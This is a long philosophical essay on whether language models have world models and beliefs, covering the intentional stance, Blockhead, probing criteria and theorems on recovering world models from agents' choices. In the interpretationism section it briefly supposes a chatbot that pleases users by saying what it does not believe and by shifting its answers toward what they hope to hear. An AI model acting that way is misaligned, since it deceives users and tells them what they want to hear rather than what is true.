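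## Philosophical arguments about which attributions need inner representations

Most philosophers who write about the inner states of language models ask about beliefs rather than world models, but the questions overlap. If Othello-GPT has a model of the board, some state of the network represents the disc on D5 as black, and that representation could be wrong. Calling the state a belief also implies that it works together with goals to guide what the network does, as a person's beliefs do. Philosophers disagree about how much of this we need to find inside a system and how much we can establish from its behaviour alone.

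### Three stances

Dennett distinguishes three strategies, or stances, for predicting what something will do. On the physical stance, we use its physical state and the laws of nature. On the design stance, we assume it will work as its designer intended. Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance*, a page of teaching notes, gives the example of a clockwork clock. We could use the physics of its parts to work out what time it will show in fifteen minutes, but it is much easier to assume that it keeps time. On the intentional stance, we suppose that the thing has beliefs and goals, and predict that it will do what is sensible given those. A chess player can predict a computer's moves this way without knowing anything about its program.

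Each shortcut saves work but depends on an assumption that may fail. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett points out that only the physical stance can predict a malfunction, though a computer has far too many physical variables for anyone to use that stance on one routinely.

The design stance helps less with a language model than with a clock. Engineers designed the architecture and the training procedure, but not the computation that the trained weights perform. Knowing that a network predicts likely text doesn't tell us how it will answer a question about Rwanda unless we already know which answer is likely. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, concludes that the intentional stance is our best tool for explaining what these models do. One commenter objects that the stance still fails at "shocking gaps" such as hallucinations. Another notes that we expect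 very different things of a thermostat that "wants" a warm room and a person who wants one, so the stance predicts little about a language model until someone specifies the details.

A Martian who could calculate the path of every particle would not need the intentional stance. Lancaster University's *Instrumentalism 2* quotes part of a contest Dennett imagines between such a Martian and an Earthling. The Earthling overhears a woman on the phone ask her husband to pick up a bottle of wine on the way home, and predicts that a car will soon stop outside and someone will get out with a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction after an enormous calculation, and is baffled that the Earthling knew the man would get back into the car after going into the shop.

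*Dennett and the Intentional Stance* explains why the Martian is a problem for Dennett. We can predict a lectern by supposing that it wants to stay where it is, but nobody thinks that lecterns have wants. To exclude them, Dennett requires that the intentional stance be necessary for predicting the system reliably and in detail. People meet this requirement when other humans predict them but not when the Martian does, because it can predict them from physics alone, so whether someone has beliefs would depend on who is predicting them.

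Dennett's answer uses the Wall Street example that beim Graben discusses. In it, Martians predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he phones in an order for 500 shares. But he could have placed the same order with countless other movements, and the market would have reacted the same way. The Martians could calculate each of those cases too, but nothing in their description groups them as orders for 500 shares. This grouping is a fact about the market that doesn't depend on who is watching.

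In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasts two views of belief. On the first, having a belief is a definite internal fact, like having a virus, and observers can make good guesses about it. On the second, which he calls interpretationism, having a belief is more like having style or talent. Dennett's own position lies between them. He thinks there are objective facts about what people believe, but that we can discover them only by taking the intentional stance.

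### Interpretationism

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is complex enough and beliefs and desires explain it best. On this view, whether the system has a particular kind of internal state doesn't directly matter.

On this view, an interpreter has to attribute beliefs and desires together. If a chatbot says that the capital of France is Lyon, it may believe this and want to inform the user, it may believe that the capital is Paris and want to mislead the user, or the user may have asked for wrong answers as a game. Because a single reply fits all of these descriptions, the interpreter has to find the combination of beliefs and desires that best fits many replies, which is possible only if the chatbot's behaviour is fairly stable.

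Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat to such attributions, because a small change in the wording of a question can greatly change a model's behaviour. One of the two replies they suggest is that each conversation involves a separate agent, so the agent in a chess session has a goal of winning that the agent in a poetry session lacks. On this view the attributions are accurate but short-lived, and, as with phonons, they are useful only if they last long enough to predict something.

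The other reply is that a model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says what it does not believe. This reply is riskier, because an interpreter who can explain any awkward answer as a lie can make almost any set of beliefs fit. So the hypothesis has to make predictions of its own, for example that the model will change its answer when a user hopes to hear a different one, but not when nobody has shown a preference.

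Coding agents, which are language models that write and test software over many steps, fit the intentional stance more easily. They break a task into parts, notice when a plan has failed, and try another. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that describing this in terms of beliefs and intentions is natural, but note that the agent's goals come from the user's instructions. They also cite Raphaël Millière's argument that current training produces a patchwork of tendencies that depend on the prompt. They conclude that the question is still open.

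Some people use the intentional stance without believing what it implies. Readers can predict what a character in a novel will do, though they know the character doesn't exist, and Murray Shanahan and colleagues have suggested treating chatbots as playing a role in a similar way. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026), Henry Shevlin asks why this works. We can predict an actor's character because the actor has real intentions about how to play it. If there is no actor behind a chatbot's role, something else has to explain why we can predict what the chatbot will do. The model might be stitching together patterns from human writing, which Shevlin compares to the Surrealist game in which players add to a story after seeing only a fragment of it. He thinks this comparison fits early models better than present-day assistants, which keep up a consistent character while they search the web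 and analyse images. A thorough interpretationist doesn't need to look for an actor, since on that view the stable, predictable character would itself have the beliefs.

### A lookup table with perfect behaviour

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block argued that it matters how a system produces its behaviour. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible exchange up to some maximum length. It holds intelligent conversations just by searching for the exchange so far and printing the matching reply. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, discuss it under its usual name, "Blockhead". The lookup table of all possible Othello games works the same way, and it seems to have no model of the board.

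The simplest reply is that Block's machine could not exist. If only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10⁸⁰ different passages of 80 tokens, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Even a model as large as DeepSeek-V4 cannot hold such a table. Millière and Buckner add that language models memorise some passages, but that their capacity to do so is limited and they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. So if a language model converses well, we can be confident that it isn't using Block's method.

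This shows only that we will never meet Blockhead, and leaves open whether Blockhead would have beliefs. Such tables are also easy to build in small domains. Tic-tac-toe has 549,946 possible sequences of moves, counting unfinished games and the empty board, and a phone could store a reply to each. Anyone who denies that this table has a model of the game needs a reason other than its size.

Another reply uses compression. The sequences in tic-tac-toe lead to only 5,478 positions, so the table stores about a hundred copies of the answer for each position on average. A program that keeps track of the board needs only one copy per position. In general, a system with b bits of memory cannot store arbitrary answers to more than b yes-or-no questions. If a network answers far more than that correctly, the answers must be related, and the network must be using those relations. An interpretationist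 could therefore require a system to be much smaller than a list of everything it does.

Requiring compression is a better reply, but it gives up the claim that only behaviour matters. The table and the program behave identically, so their behaviour is equally compressible, but they differ in how much they have to store. The requirement is therefore a condition on the system's internals, though a weak one that doesn't specify which parts stand for what. Meeting it doesn't show that a network has a world model, because a large collection of rules of thumb is also much smaller than the table.

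The last reply appeals to what a system would do in other circumstances. If this means other inputs, it doesn't help, because Block's table already covers every input up to its length limit. That limit isn't a decisive difference between the table and a person either, since nobody can hold an infinitely long conversation.

Changing something inside the system is more revealing. Suppose X takes the centre, O takes a corner and X takes an edge. If X had taken the edge first and the centre second, the position would be the same, but the table has a separate row for that order, and altering one row leaves the other unchanged. In a program that tracks the board, changing the stored contents of the centre square changes the reply whichever order the players used. The table has no single entry that would have this effect, so one would have to find and rewrite every relevant row.

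Interpretationists can either accept that the table has a model of the game, or say that a useful description must also predict what happens when we change the system's parts. The second option seems better to me only if we want "world model" to mark the difference between the table and the program, but most people who use the term care about that difference.

 The second option also keeps Dennett's standard of usefulness and merely widens the range of things to predict.

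### Conditions on inner states

Representationalists hold that a system believes something only if it has an internal state that has that content and plays the right causal role. Harding's three criteria set minimal requirements for such a state. It must carry information about something, the system must use that information, and the state must be able to misrepresent. Millière and Buckner show how to test for all three, using the example of a model that has to make a verb agree with its subject.

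Suppose a sentence has a singular subject but the model predicts a plural verb. Researchers use a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, to check whether the model has encoded the subject as plural. If it has, they shift the activations towards "singular" without changing anything else. If the model then predicts a singular verb, that is good reason to think the original mistake came from misrepresenting the subject.

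Millière and Buckner add that a test like this presupposes a standard of correctness. If flies usually cause a certain state in a frog's brain but bees sometimes do, we could say the state means "fly" and is sometimes wrong, or that it means "fly or bee" and is always right. To choose between these interpretations, we need a theory of what the state is supposed to indicate.

Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions from different philosophical theories of representation and argue that language models meet each of them.

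| Condition | What it requires | Some of the evidence they cite |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Internal states carry information about the world | Probes can read the board from Othello-GPT's activations |
| Causal efficacy | Those states affect what the system does | Editing the activations changes the moves that Othello-GPT predicts |
| Folk-psychological reasoning | The states affect behaviour in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning | GPT-4 judges whether something is a mop from its structure, purpose and use, much as people do |
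| Structure | Relations among the states mirror relations among the things they represent | Models' internal vectors for colour words partly match how similar people find the colours |
| Selection | The states acquired their role through a process like evolution | Training keeps changes to the weights that reduce errors |

Taken together, the evidence is weaker than the table may suggest, because it comes from different networks. Evidence that Othello-GPT meets the first two conditions and GPT-4 meets the third doesn't show that either network meets all five for the same content. Some of the evidence also concerns behaviour rather than inner states. In one experiment that Goldstein and Levinstein cite under structure, researchers showed GPT-3 grids of zeros containing a single 1, with examples naming the 1's direction. After examples from the north and east only, GPT-3 could also name southern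 and western directions. Its answers reflected the relations between directions, but the experiment did not examine whether its activations did.

Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that the conditions come in degrees and that even a robot vacuum cleaner partly meets some of them. They conclude that language models represent the world, but leave open whether these representations are beliefs, since a belief must guide behaviour stably across prompts.

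Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what would make an internal state count as a belief. They consider it a live hypothesis that models track whether sentences are true, because this would often help them to produce good text. They propose four requirements:

- **Accuracy:** the states that mark sentences as true should mostly go with true sentences.
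- **Coherence:** a model that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark its negation as false, and so on for other logical relations.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading the state should work for geography, chemistry and other subjects.
- **Use:** the model should rely on the state when it produces its output.

Of the four requirements, a lookup table most obviously fails uniformity. Its rows share no feature that means "the centre square is taken", and reading that from the row numbers would require another table. Current probes for truth in language models do not clearly meet all four requirements either.

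### Belief and acceptance

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that a state could meet all four requirements and still not be a belief. It might instead be what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance, treating something as settled for the purpose of acting. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent when preparing a defence, whatever the lawyer believes. Like beliefs, accepted claims guide behaviour, can concern any subject, and must be reasonably consistent with each other.

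Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by how they change. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same from one context to another, while what someone accepts depends on what is at stake. Someone who believes that a train journey takes an hour might accept that figure when planning a visit to a friend, but plan on two hours for a job interview without changing that belief.

Researchers usually train a truth probe on a list of labelled sentences, which contains no information about how the model would treat the same sentence with different stakes or new evidence. Friedman and Duede also point out that a probe might be detecting something that usually coincides with truth, such as what experts widely believe. They recommend studying behaviour in many contexts, partly with tools for examining a network's internals.

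Friedman and Duede's argument is convincing about probes as ordinarily used, but it doesn't rule out better probe experiments. Researchers could put the same claim into prompts that vary the evidence and the stakes independently, and see which changes the probe's reading. If the reading changed with the evidence but not with the stakes, acceptance would be a poor explanation of it. Friedman and Duede say that designing suitable data for this would be a research task in itself, which is a practical obstacle.

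The distinction between believing a claim and merely accepting it matters more for some systems than for others. Othello-GPT has nothing at stake in its record of the board, and it makes little difference whether we call that record a belief. A chatbot, however, often has to go along with a user's assumptions or write as a character in a story. To predict what it will do after the story ends, we need to know which claims it accepted without believing them.

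### What training selects for

Goldstein and Levinstein's selection condition comes from teleosemantics, a family of theories on which a state's content depends on what the state is for. In *Teleosemantics*, David Papineau gives the example of monkeys that respond to three different alarm calls by running into trees, looking up or looking down. These responses help them survive leopards, eagles and snakes respectively. Each call therefore means that the corresponding predator is near, and it is false when that predator is absent.

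We can apply the same analysis to Othello-GPT by treating its early layers as the monkey that calls and its later layers as the monkeys that respond. Training favoured whatever reduced errors in predicting moves. If the later layers respond to a certain activation by predicting moves that are legal when D5 is black, that response reduces errors when D5 is black. On this account, the activation represents D5 as black, and it misrepresents the board if it occurs when D5 is white.

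Language about the real world is a harder case. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (ICML 2026) argues that the selection history of language models doesn't give them representations of the world. It claims that in the first stage of training, activations come to represent only which words occur together. Later training, in which people judge the model's answers, is said to redirect them towards what people believe. If all the raters wrongly thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would favour the answer "Sydney", so it seems to select for agreement with the raters rather than for truth.

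Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reach the opposite conclusion. As Millière and Buckner explain their argument, raters reward answers for their factual accuracy, so training selects internal states for their contribution to accuracy. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, replies that this connection to the world is the raters' own, which the model has only through them. He argues that teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals that feed and flee, whereas training selects language models for producing adequate language.

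The Sydney example settles this less clearly than it may seem to. A teacher with the same mistaken belief would also reward pupils for saying "Sydney", but the pupils would have a false belief about Australia, not a true belief about their teacher. Defenders of the challenge can answer that children, unlike language models, have other contact with the world and an evolved capacity for forming beliefs. The case against language models then depends on more than who gives the rewards.

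Developers also train models on programming tasks in which the reward depends on whether the code passes a set of tests, rather than on people's opinions. People wrote the tests, but whether the code passes depends on what the computer does when it runs the code, and the result may surprise the programmer. The challenge is therefore much weaker for what models represent about programs than for what they represent about geography. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also limits its conclusion, arguing that a system can understand things about the world without having states directed at the world.

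### Scepticism about the word "belief"

Other sceptics focus less on what is inside a model than on the human practices in which we talk about belief. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Shanahan compares a person who says that Burundi is south of Rwanda with a simple chatbot that says the same. The chatbot's model computes which words are likely to come next. Shanahan argues that knowing "Burundi" is likely to follow certain words is different from knowing where Burundi is. Similarly, someone who knows that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" does not thereby know a fact about the world.

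The example shows that the two kinds of knowledge differ, but not that a model has only one of them. Training rewards a model for predicting tokens, but Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to conclude from this that predicting tokens is all the model does. A model might represent where Burundi is because this helps it predict the words.

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) says that he is asking when it is appropriate to use the word "belief", and rejects readers' interpretation that he considers a language model nothing more than a predictor of tokens. In his view, the word originally applied to creatures that find things out and then change what they do. A person who is asked whether a pot is full of water can go and look, but a simple chatbot can't. Shanahan thinks that "belief" needs fewer caveats for a system that can process images, fewer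 still for one that can fetch web pages or run code, and fewest for one that controls a body. By this standard, the word suits a coding agent that runs a program, reads the error message and corrects its mistake much better than it suits the chatbots of 2022.

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that a language model's words count as correct or justified only because of how people take them up. He relies on inferentialism, the theory that what someone means depends on their place in a practice of giving and asking for reasons. Robert Brandom, its best-known defender, describes people as keeping score of what each speaker is committed to and entitled to say. If a person makes a false claim, others can demand a justification and hold the speaker responsible. In Fenoglio's view, when people talk to a language model, only the people do any of this.

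Fenoglio argues that whether a model has commitments does not depend on how capable it is, because being committed is a position in a social practice, not an ability. Even a model that reported accurately on its own internal states would not take on commitments by doing so. He leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems such a position.

The argument might justify caution about saying that a chatbot asserts or promises something, but it has little bearing on world models. Othello-GPT could keep an accurate record of the board, and use it to predict moves, without owing anyone a justification. No observation of a model could count against Fenoglio's conclusion, so the conclusion doesn't help us predict what any model will do.

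Inferentialists disagree with one another on this subject. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) describes a model's truth claims as expressing its commitments in a conversation, whereas Fenoglio denies that a model can have such commitments. The paper still regards language models as evidence against representation. It argues that nothing guarantees a model stays connected to the world, because people can alter the training data and ratings as they like. But representation doesn't require such a guarantee, since a map printed with the wrong coastline is still a map of that coast.

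### A modest case for attribution

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine two common ways of arguing that language models have no mental states in *Deflating Deflationism*. One is to cite the models' failures. If a student does well on one teacher's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, we suspect the student has memorised answers. Similarly, a model that fails on slightly altered problems may lack the ability it seemed to have.

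Grzankowski and colleagues agree that failures are evidence, but warn that they often have other explanations. A model may miscount the r's in "strawberry" because its input consists of tokens rather than letters. People make comparable mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the Ark, many say two without noticing that it should be Noah, and nobody concludes from this that they can't reason.

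The other kind of argument appeals to how a model works or how it came about, for instance by saying that the model is only multiplying matrices. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that such an explanation can replace one in terms of beliefs only if the two compete and it is the better one. They may be compatible, since we can explain human behaviour by describing neurons without giving up beliefs. Matrix multiplication is also an uninformative explanation, because it would fit any output. If we say instead that a model can reason about what other people believe, we predict that it will succeed at other tasks that need this ability.

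These replies are in some tension. Explanations in terms of beliefs are more informative only because they could turn out to be wrong, and tests on altered problems are one of the main ways to find out whether they are. If a defender blames every failure on tokenization or a human-like bias, the explanation predicts no more than a description of the model as matrix multiplication. These excuses should be testable too. For example, if tokenization is the problem, a model should count the letters in a word more accurately when spaces separate them.

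Grzankowski and colleagues then defend "modest inflationism". They argue that people's readiness to describe chatbots as believing and wanting things is some evidence in favour of doing so, although scientific findings can outweigh it. They apply this to belief, desire and knowledge, which we can understand in undemanding terms, but urge much more caution about consciousness. Shevlin draws a similar line by comparing the verbs "fly" and "swim". We say that aeroplanes fly, though they do it very differently from birds, but we don't say that submarines swim. He thinks "belief" may be like "fly", and "pain" more like "swim".

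Grzankowski and colleagues use an undemanding account of belief from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, which still requires a belief to be an internal state that has content and plays the causal role that beliefs play in everyday explanations. They call such a state an "F-belief". They argue that F-beliefs are a real kind of mental state, which a language model might share with us, though Fodor's account may leave out much of what human belief involves.

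This answers the worry that their lower standard makes the claim trivial, because a system could behave exactly like a believer and still have no F-beliefs. People who chatted with Block's machine would attribute beliefs to it as readily as they do to any chatbot. They would have to look inside it for states with the right content and causal role to discover that it had none.

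## Theorems that recover a world model from behaviour

Since 1970, several researchers have tried to prove that any system that does certain jobs well must have a model of its surroundings. If such a proof applied to language models, people could attribute world models to them from their behaviour alone. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, come close to such a proof for idealised agents, but their theorem is about what can be inferred from an agent's choices and leaves open how the agent works.

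### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby stated their conclusion in the title of their 1970 paper: "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." A regulator responds to a system's state to keep some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Conant and Ashby measured steadiness by entropy, which is low when the outcome is predictable. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) states the theorem, the simplest regulators that minimise this entropy always respond to the same state in the same way. Their response is therefore a function of the system's state, and Conant and Ashby count this function as a model.

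Richens and colleagues object that the function may be constant. If a heater worked best when always on, "always on" would count as its model of the weather. Li and colleagues started their own definition from the idea of a model that mirrors its world, but they think the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in realistic settings.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add that the theorem covers only regulators that are not needlessly complex. They prove a version that covers every good regulator, but in this version the model is something an observer attributes to the regulator. It uses a set of combinations of agent state and environment state that all count as good, and that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. When the agent is in state x, the observer interprets it as believing that the environment is in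 one of the states that the set combines with x. These beliefs always change consistently with what the agent does and senses.

Even a doorstop has a model in this sense. It has only one state, so the observer attributes the same belief to it at all times, whereas a detective's beliefs change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues follow Dennett in holding that the observer chooses the interpretation, but the patterns that make it possible are real. Their theorem makes it so easy to attribute beliefs that the interesting question is how much those beliefs vary with the agent's state.

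Control engineers have a stronger result, the internal model principle. A controller can regulate perfectly against a given class of disturbances only if it contains a copy of the process that generates them. The principle concerns the controller's internal structure, but it applies only to perfect regulation, which few systems achieve.

### Competence at many goals

Richens and colleagues avoid the constant function by requiring an agent to succeed at many different goals. Their agent acts in a controlled Markov process with a finite set of states, at least two actions, and a transition model giving the probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′. The probabilities don't change over time, every state can be reached from every other by some sequence of actions, and the agent always sees which state it is in.

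The simplest goal is to reach some state now, at the next step or eventually, possibly while taking a particular action. Goals can form a sequence, and "or" can join several sequences so that completing any one is enough. The depth n of a goal is the number of items in its longest sequence. The agent is a policy, a function that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action.

The theorem assumes that the agent is competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible policy's chance, where δ is the failure rate. If the best policy would succeed 80 percent of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent must succeed at least 60 percent of the time. The assumption places no conditions on the agent's training or internal design.

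### Reading a probability off the agent's choices

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner in the hall has a 0.3 probability of getting over a raised threshold into the kitchen each time it tries. An investigator who doesn't know this figure can find it by giving the robot a choice. It can turn left first and then get into the kitchen at most k times in ten attempts, or turn right first and then get in more than k times. It returns to the hall after each attempt. The two options exclude each other, so the robot's first turn shows which one it has chosen.

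A competent robot goes for the likelier option. The number of successes follows a binomial distribution, which gives these chances:

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Best choice | Choices open to a robot with δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | more than k | more than k |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | more than k | either |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | at most k | either |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | at most k | at most k |

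The investigator raises k from zero and notes where the robot first switches to "at most k". The best possible robot switches at k = 3, and dividing by the ten attempts gives an estimate of 0.3. With δ = 0.5, the robot may take the worse option when the two are fairly close, so it could switch at 2, 3 or 4, giving an estimate of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state recovers the whole transition model.

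With m attempts, the goal has depth n = 2m + 1, one item for the first turn and two for each attempt. The number of successes has mean mP and standard deviation √(mP(1−P)). Richens and colleagues use a form of Chebyshev's inequality to show that the switch can't be further from the mean than this standard deviation divided by √(1−δ). Dividing by m and replacing m with (n−1)/2 gives their main result, for an estimate P̂:

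|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) ).

When n = 101, which allows 50 attempts, and P = 0.5, the estimate is off by at most about 0.07 if δ = 0 and 0.10 if δ = 0.5. Greater depth can make up for frequent failure. If an agent had only a hundredth of the best possible success rate but maintained that rate up to a depth of 10,001, its behaviour would still give P to within about 0.07.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare transitions. If P is 0.01 and δ = 0, the bound is about 0.014, which is larger than P itself. The chance of no success in 50 attempts is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent, so even the best agent bets on "at most zero", just as it would if the transition were impossible. It can therefore choose correctly without having learned that the transition can happen. Reducing the bound to a tenth of P would take goals of depth about 20,000. This gap is important when the rare transition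 is dangerous, such as a fall down the stairs.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals all concern the next step need not have learned any of these probabilities. It only needs to know which action is most likely to achieve its goal. Its choices may show that turning left works at least as often as turning right, but they put no limit on how often either works. If every action had the same effects, any choice would be optimal, whatever the probabilities were.

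### The experiment

To test the method, Richens and colleagues generated a random world with 20 states and five actions, in which each action could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, ten agents for each amount of training, and questioned them using a simplified version of the procedure. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them, but the estimates were still fairly accurate. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error fell from 0.066 with questions of depth 10 to 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 600.

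The plateau probably comes from the agents' own mistakes. Ten thousand steps give each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 trials on average, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 trials produces an average error of about 0.03. The procedure seems to have recovered what the agents had learned, including their errors.

However, these agents were model-based. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used the estimates to plan. The procedure had access only to the agents' choices, so the experiment fairly tests whether the procedure can recover an existing model. The experiment provides no evidence that agents without an explicit model contain one. The argument for that claim depends entirely on the theorem.

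### Randomness, hidden states and uneven ability

The original proof requires an agent that sees everything and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin for every either-or question would have at least half the best chance of success, yet its choices would reveal nothing. The guarantee for agents that choose partly at random is weaker. At depth 101, with P = 0.5 and δ = 0.4, the error bound is about 0.18 instead of 0.09.

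Cifuentes also simplifies the questions. The robot's choice about ten attempts, written out in full, joins 1,024 sequences, one for each pattern of success and failure. A choice between two sequences is enough, such as one success or three failures in a row. The robot would choose the three failures, because their probability is 0.7³, or about 0.34, while the probability of a success is 0.3. Offered one success or four failures, it would choose the success, because 0.7⁴ is about 0.24. If the robot is optimal, the investigator can conclude from these two choices that P lies between 0.28 and 0.32.

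Cifuentes shows that the theorem holds even when states are hidden and the agent sees only unreliable signs of where it is, or no signs at all. The goals refer to the true states, and after its first choice the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random until the required events happen. It can even achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concerned only what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need to know the transition probabilities.

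Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, asks what an agent needs when its tasks do concern observations. Different hidden worlds can produce the same observations, so no one can recover the true transition model from the agent's behaviour without further assumptions. Nayebi proves instead that a competent agent's memory must distinguish between histories that call for different predictions. Suppose a light will come on with probability 0.8 after one history and 0.2 after another, and the agent must bet on whether it will. The right bet succeeds 80 percent of the time and the wrong bet 20 percent, so always betting wrongly puts the agent's success rate 75 percent below the best possible. An agent that can't tell the histories apart bets the same way after both, so it is wrong half the time on average and falls 37.5 percent short. An agent that falls only 3 percent short on average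 bets wrongly 4 percent of the time, so something in its memory must differ between the two histories.

Nayebi's theorems also require only a low average failure rate over a set of test tasks, whereas Richens and colleagues assume a limit on the failure rate for every goal. But Nayebi's theorems show only that the agent's memory must preserve the distinctions that the tasks test. The recovered model gives the probability of each result of each action, which isn't everything one might call causal knowledge. When an action fails, the model doesn't determine whether a different action would have worked on that occasion.

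Real agents are good at some things and bad at others, and Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that this is unavoidable in one respect. For any failure rate below 1, there is a goal depth at which a deterministic agent will exceed it, if the agent falls short of the best policy and acts only on the present state and its goal. This happens because small shortfalls multiply. If an agent is one percent less likely than the best policy to get through some stage of a task, its success rate on a goal that repeats the stage 500 times is under one percent of the best policy's.

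Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time. They certify a transition if the agent's choices about it are consistent with a low failure rate, and prove a tighter bound for certified transitions. In a maze with 625 states, their agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were at certified transitions, but often got stuck in loops on its way to a pen and paper at uncertified ones. Certification requires the transition's true probability, or a good independent estimate of it. Investigators can therefore use the method to check whether an agent knows what they already know, but not to discover what it knows about a domain unfamiliar to them.

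### What follows about the agent's insides

The theorem of Richens and colleagues is easiest to understand by comparing two worlds. If a transition probability differs between them by more than the sum of the two error bounds, no single policy can be competent in both. A competent policy therefore carries information about which world it suits, and that information must have come from somewhere, such as training. Richens and colleagues call learning such a policy "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model.

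The theorem does not imply that any part of the agent holds the model. It concerns the agent's policy, meaning its responses to all histories and goals. Recovering a single probability takes several questions, each with a different goal, and the model exists only in the pattern of answers. While the robot pursues any one of these goals, its activations might contain only the information needed to make that choice. A lookup table of responses would satisfy the theorem as well as a planner would. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the agent uses the model, for example to plan.

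The theorems address the suspicion that a clever enough readout can find a model anywhere, because their procedure is the same for every agent and world that meets the assumptions and isn't trained on examples. But the investigator has to supply the list of states. The procedure estimates the transition probabilities implied by the agent's choices, but it doesn't show whether the agent divides the world into those states.

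The theorem thus establishes very little for someone who wants world models to be among a network's basic parts. It is worth more by Dennett's criterion. The transition model of the experimental world has 2,000 probabilities, while the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so a short description covers an enormous range of choices. But that description is also an accurate account of the world, and anyone who knew how the world worked could predict a competent agent's choices without attributing anything to it. Attributing a world model to an agent helps more with prediction when the agent is wrong about the world.

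Richens and colleagues offer a variant for that case. It assumes that the agent is nearly optimal according to its own model, which may be a false model of the world, and the procedure then recovers that model. This allows for misrepresentation, one of Harding's criteria for representation, but the variant assumes that the agent has a model instead of proving it.

### How well the assumptions fit a language model

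The theorem doesn't apply to Othello-GPT because nobody gives the model goals. Othello also doesn't meet the theorem's condition that every state be reachable from every other, since each move adds a disc and no position can recur within a game. A chatbot or coding agent is a better fit because it receives instructions along with a history and responds with an action.

Even so, a coding agent sees only the files it has opened, can delete a file that has no backup, and usually chooses its words partly at random. The extensions by Cifuentes and Nayebi deal with some of these differences, but not with irreversible actions. The size of the world is another obstacle. Even if only 20 yes-or-no facts about a computer mattered, there would be about a million states, and about a trillion probabilities to recover for each action.

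Measuring competence is difficult too. The failure rate is measured relative to the best possible policy, and one generally has to know the transition probabilities already to work out how well that policy would do. Developers can measure an agent's average success on a set of tasks, which is closer to what Nayebi assumes. Success at long tasks then shows that the agent keeps track of whatever differences between situations it needs to do those tasks well, but not that it has a transition model for the whole computer.

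### Goals and planning

Attributing a world model to an agent from its behaviour also depends on what the agent is trying to do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how little behaviour reveals about this. Someone who loses every game of chess may be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent as a reward function R, which scores each action in each state, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. They assume that the investigator knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so watching the agent for longer can't help.

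For any policy and any reward function whatever, some planner leads from one to the other. Three of the possible pairs are particularly simple:

- The agent always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and whatever it does has a reward of 1 while everything else has 0.
- The agent always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and whatever it does has a reward of −1 while everything else has 0.
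- The agent ignores rewards and just follows its policy, and all rewards are zero.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't exclude these pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a pair. Any program for a realistic pair can compute the policy, and a few more lines turn the policy into one of the three pairs above, so none of the three can be much longer than the simplest pair. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also takes only a few lines, so an agent that wants the opposite and plans perversely is about as simple as the original. These results hold for programming languages that express such operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann argue but can't prove that a realistic account of a human being would be longer than the three simple pairs, because it would have to specify each bias and its strength. For instance,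 an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

They conclude that investigators need "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely or what counts as approximately rational, and can't get these from observation alone.

Richens and colleagues make assumptions of this kind from the start. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inferring preferences derives a goal from a policy and a world model. Their procedure derives a world model from a policy and a goal, so the investigator must already know the goal. They also assume that the agent pursues that goal competently, because they limit how often it can fail.

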